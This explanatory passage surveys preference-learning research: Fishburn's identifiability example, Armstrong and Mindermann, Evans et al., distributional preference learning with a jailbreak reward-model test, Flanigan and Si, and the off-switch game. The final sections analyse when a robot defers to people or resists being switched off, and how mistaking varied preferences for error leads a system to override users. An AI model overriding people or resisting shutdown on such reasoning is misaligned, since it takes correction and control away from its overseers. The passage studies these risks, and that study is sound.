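Even a real change can be hard to interpret. A participant may stop using a feature after thinking about it or because the task has become tedious. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices may look the same in both cases.

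### Different populations, identical choices

With groups of people, even choices from every possible menu may not reveal how preferences are distributed. Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options. Here they are genres, ranked from best to worst by the listeners in two towns:

| | Half the listeners | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | rock, pop, country, folk | pop, rock, folk, country |
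| Town B | rock, pop, folk, country | pop, rock, country, folk |

In both towns, rock and pop each get half the choices whenever both are available. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If neither is available, country and folk each get half. Since these shares are the same in both towns for every menu, we can't use them to tell the towns apart.

Yet in Town A, everyone who prefers rock to pop also prefers country to folk, while in Town B, everyone who prefers rock to pop prefers folk to country. A service that can offer a rock fan only country or folk should recommend country in Town A and folk in Town B. The shares don't show which preferences occur in the same person, but asking a few listeners both questions would.

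Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that choices from every menu determine, for each option, the probability that a given set of options, and no others, rank above it. This is enough to determine the whole distribution over rankings when there are three options, but not always when there are four or more.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the possibilities. A Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's rule to rankings by assuming that a person uses it to pick a favourite, then applies it again to the remaining options until all are ranked. A mixture of these models describes several groups, each with its own utilities. The mixture is identifiable if only one set of group sizes and utilities could produce the observed probabilities, ignoring the order in which we list the groups.

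Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that complete rankings can identify every mixture of two groups if and only if they cover at least four options. More generally, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options can't identify every mixture of k groups. Rankings of ten options can still identify mixtures of up to 24 groups, except in special cases.

These results need complete rankings and unlimited data, and a purchase record provides neither. They also assume that each group's own variation follows Luce's rule, so a learner that relies on these results will treat any other pattern of error as evidence of another group.

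### Why simplicity does not settle the question

The record of 70 rock and 30 country picks also fits a listener who always wants country but picks the wrong genre 70% of the time. Most people would reject this explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could do the same by favouring simple explanations.

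They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Any reward function is compatible with this behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. Three explanations are especially easy to construct:

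| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed pattern that no desire affects |
| Exactly what they do each time | Perfectly |
| Anything but what they do each time | As badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument goes as follows:

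1. A planner and a reward function together generate the behaviour, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. Each explanation in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a brief instruction, such as "the person wants whatever they do".
3. These explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to give the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

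Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. If we flip the sign of every value in the reward function, and the planner flips them back before choosing actions, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

The proofs assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and that nobody has found a simple way to derive them from behaviour.

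All the competing explanations predict the same behaviour, so the result doesn't prevent us from predicting what a customer will buy. It matters for a system meant to help people get what they want. Without assumptions about the planner, such a system's loss under some compatible reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

The tests for the music account rely on assumptions of this kind. A long run of country songs is evidence against slips only if we assume that slips don't come in runs. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer preferences and errors too.

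### Assuming particular mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already worked through a case of this kind. They assume that people may have false beliefs, give in to temptation or choose with some random noise. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by

1/(1 + kd).

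With k = 1 and time measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

In the lunch example, Alice values the vegetarian café more than the doughnut shop, but she passes the shop on her way there and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

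In the main test, a simulated person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by a detour like Beth's. A simple count of meals suggests a preference for doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and noise by how well they predict the routes. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Without temptation as a possible explanation, the program infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

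The detour is important evidence because random slips would rarely produce a long walk around a shop. But a false belief could produce one. The person may have set out for noodles without knowing that the noodle shop further along the route had closed, then settled for the café. Evans and colleagues showed people a single route of this kind without saying what the walker knew, and people explained it by false beliefs more often than by temptation.

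They also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The standard error is 7 percentage points, so this is indistinguishable from an even split. It is still evidence that people don't just count meals, because if they did, almost everyone would have answered doughnuts.

The program's answer also depends on its starting assumptions. If they make high levels of noise less likely, the probability that the person prefers the café rises above 0.59. There was no real diner, so the answer could be checked only against other people's judgements. Those judgements come from the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard for future tests.

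### When a model pools people who differ

Most systems that learn from many raters don't try to separate error from disagreement. They fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the model as input. This includes the rater's identity, mood and momentary errors.

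They prove that if all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, on average. For example, suppose that 60% of customers rank pepperoni first, mushrooms second and plain third, while 40% rank mushrooms first, plain second and pepperoni third:

| | Beats pepperoni | Beats mushrooms | Beats plain | Average |
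|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mushrooms | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Plain | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most customers prefer pepperoni to either mushrooms or plain pizza, but mushrooms have the highest average. The fitted model therefore ranks mushrooms first and predicts that customers will choose them over pepperoni 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without the comparisons to plain pizza, the model would have ranked pepperoni first.

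Raters can exploit this. If the pepperoni fans falsely claim to prefer plain to mushrooms, the average for mushrooms falls to 40% and pepperoni wins.

Pure error is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, then under mild conditions the fitted model ranks the options by their average utility. The ranking can be wrong when hidden differences affect some options more than others.

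In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and 20% of its users have low incomes. Information about a grant for low-income students might have a value of 10 for each of them and −1 for everyone else, who would find it an inconvenience. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users vote against including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

A better algorithm couldn't reliably fix this, because the votes would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to each low-income student. The average would then be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be right by this measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

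### Learning a spread of utilities

Their proposal is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a variance σ², and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

Thurstone's equal-noise model gives every option the same σ, but here an option that divides opinion can have a larger σ. The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it may remain even as more comparisons are collected.

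One test of the method used Anthropic's public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model trained on all the pairs had no information about which criterion applied to each. In models trained on one criterion, the options explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. In the model trained on all the pairs, they explained only 53%, a sign that relevant information was missing.

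The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful. The distributional model in this table learns a probability for each of several fixed utility levels.

| Model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
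|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, usual scoring | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer by the low end of its distribution, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score. The improvement came from cautious scoring, because without it the distributional model did worse than the standard one.

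The method can detect that context is missing but can't identify it, because careless raters, changing moods and settled disagreements can all widen the spread. The method also learns a separate distribution for each option, so it doesn't record which preferences occur together in the same person, which is the only difference between Town A and Town B. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine the options with the widest spread to find out why opinions differ.

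### Conflict within one person

One person can have reasons for both answers without making an error. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models someone with several priorities for how an automated system should make decisions. If a runaway trolley must hit one of two groups, the person may want the system both to save the most people and to save their family.

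Their model adds up the reasons for each answer separately. With invented numbers, two choices might look like this:

| What should the trolley spare? | For the first | For the second | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A standard random utility model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same nearly even odds in both cases. In Flanigan and Si's model, a low total means indifference, while a high total with a relatively small difference means conflict. They prove that standard models, including Bradley–Terry, are the special case in which neither state can occur and every decision can be judged on each priority separately from the others.

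Fairness often can't be judged one decision at a time. Suppose a system has two goods to give to Ann and Bob, and a person wants each of them to get one. Who should get the first good depends on who gets the second, so if we ask that person only about the first, the reasons for giving it to Ann cancel the reasons for giving it to Bob. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of comparisons can reveal the weight of a priority whose reasons always cancel like this.

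The learner can then make a very bad decision. Suppose Ann is a relative, and the person gives equality a weight of 99% and family 1%. The answers reflect only the family priority, so the learner gives both goods to Ann. By the person's own weights, this scores 0.01, while one good each scores 0.995. The proof assumes that people treat all possible decisions about the other good alike. Someone who assumed Ann would get the second good would choose Bob for the first, and that answer would reflect the priority on equality.

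### The case against treating conflict as noise

People seem to experience such conflicts. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or correcting themselves, and eight did so on at least two of the three decisions.

Ordinary noise tends to average out, but people may settle conflicts in ways that don't. Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose between candidates with five features, and who fell back on a simple habit whenever they were conflicted or indifferent. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model. Regret is the utility lost by following the learned rule, as a share of the range available:

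| How the person settled hard choices | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so a forced answer may be good enough for routine decisions. The worst cases are a stronger objection to forcing answers, especially in fields like organ allocation. A forced answer also hides that the person didn't fully endorse it, which a designer might want to know before automating the decision.

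Letting people report indecision made learning faster. In one set of simulations, the error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2, when people could say they were undecided. It was 0.16 when they had to choose and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Distinguishing conflict from indifference barely helped. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

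### When should an AI system defer?

How a system interprets inconsistent choices affects whether it should let people overrule it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's utilities from their stated preferences and then considers a new action, such as trying a different risotto recipe. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off.

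A simplified version shows what is at stake. Suppose that the action is worth either +1 or −1 to the person, compared with doing nothing. The robot thinks it is good with probability q, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 2q − 1
- doing nothing: 0
- deferring: q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e = q − e

Deferring to the person is best when q, the robot's probability that the action is good, is between e and 1 − e, where e is the person's error rate. If the person never errs, a robot with any doubt should defer. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot should act without asking once it is more than 90% sure the action is good.

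If a system treats the country picks on the music account as errors, it infers a 30% error rate and should override the listener whenever it is more than 70% sure of what they want. If the picks came from changing moods, the listener was right every time, and the system should almost always defer. Mistaking varied preferences for error can therefore lead a system to override people who know what they want.

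In their fuller model, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always accept supervision from a fully rational person. If the person makes errors, the robot will accept supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about the person's utilities. Such uncertainty is not sufficient, because the robot in the example is only 80% sure and still won't defer to someone who errs 30% of the time.

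A second paper by the same three researchers, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), extends the argument to incomplete preferences. A person's preferences are incomplete if the person can't rank some pairs of options and doesn't consider them equally good. A person forced to choose between such options may answer differently on different days, and the paper proves that the robot will then treat that person as error-prone. In the simplified version, a person who seems to choose at random has an e of 0.5, and the robot never gains by deferring.

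Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to leave options unranked. One way to model this is to give each person several utility functions and assume they reject an option only if another is better on all of them. A cook who cares about taste and health could then keep both a rich risotto and a light one without appearing inconsistent.

They instead give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over the robot's task. No benefit from finishing the task can then justify ignoring the instruction, so obedience no longer depends on how the robot has interpreted the person's past choices.
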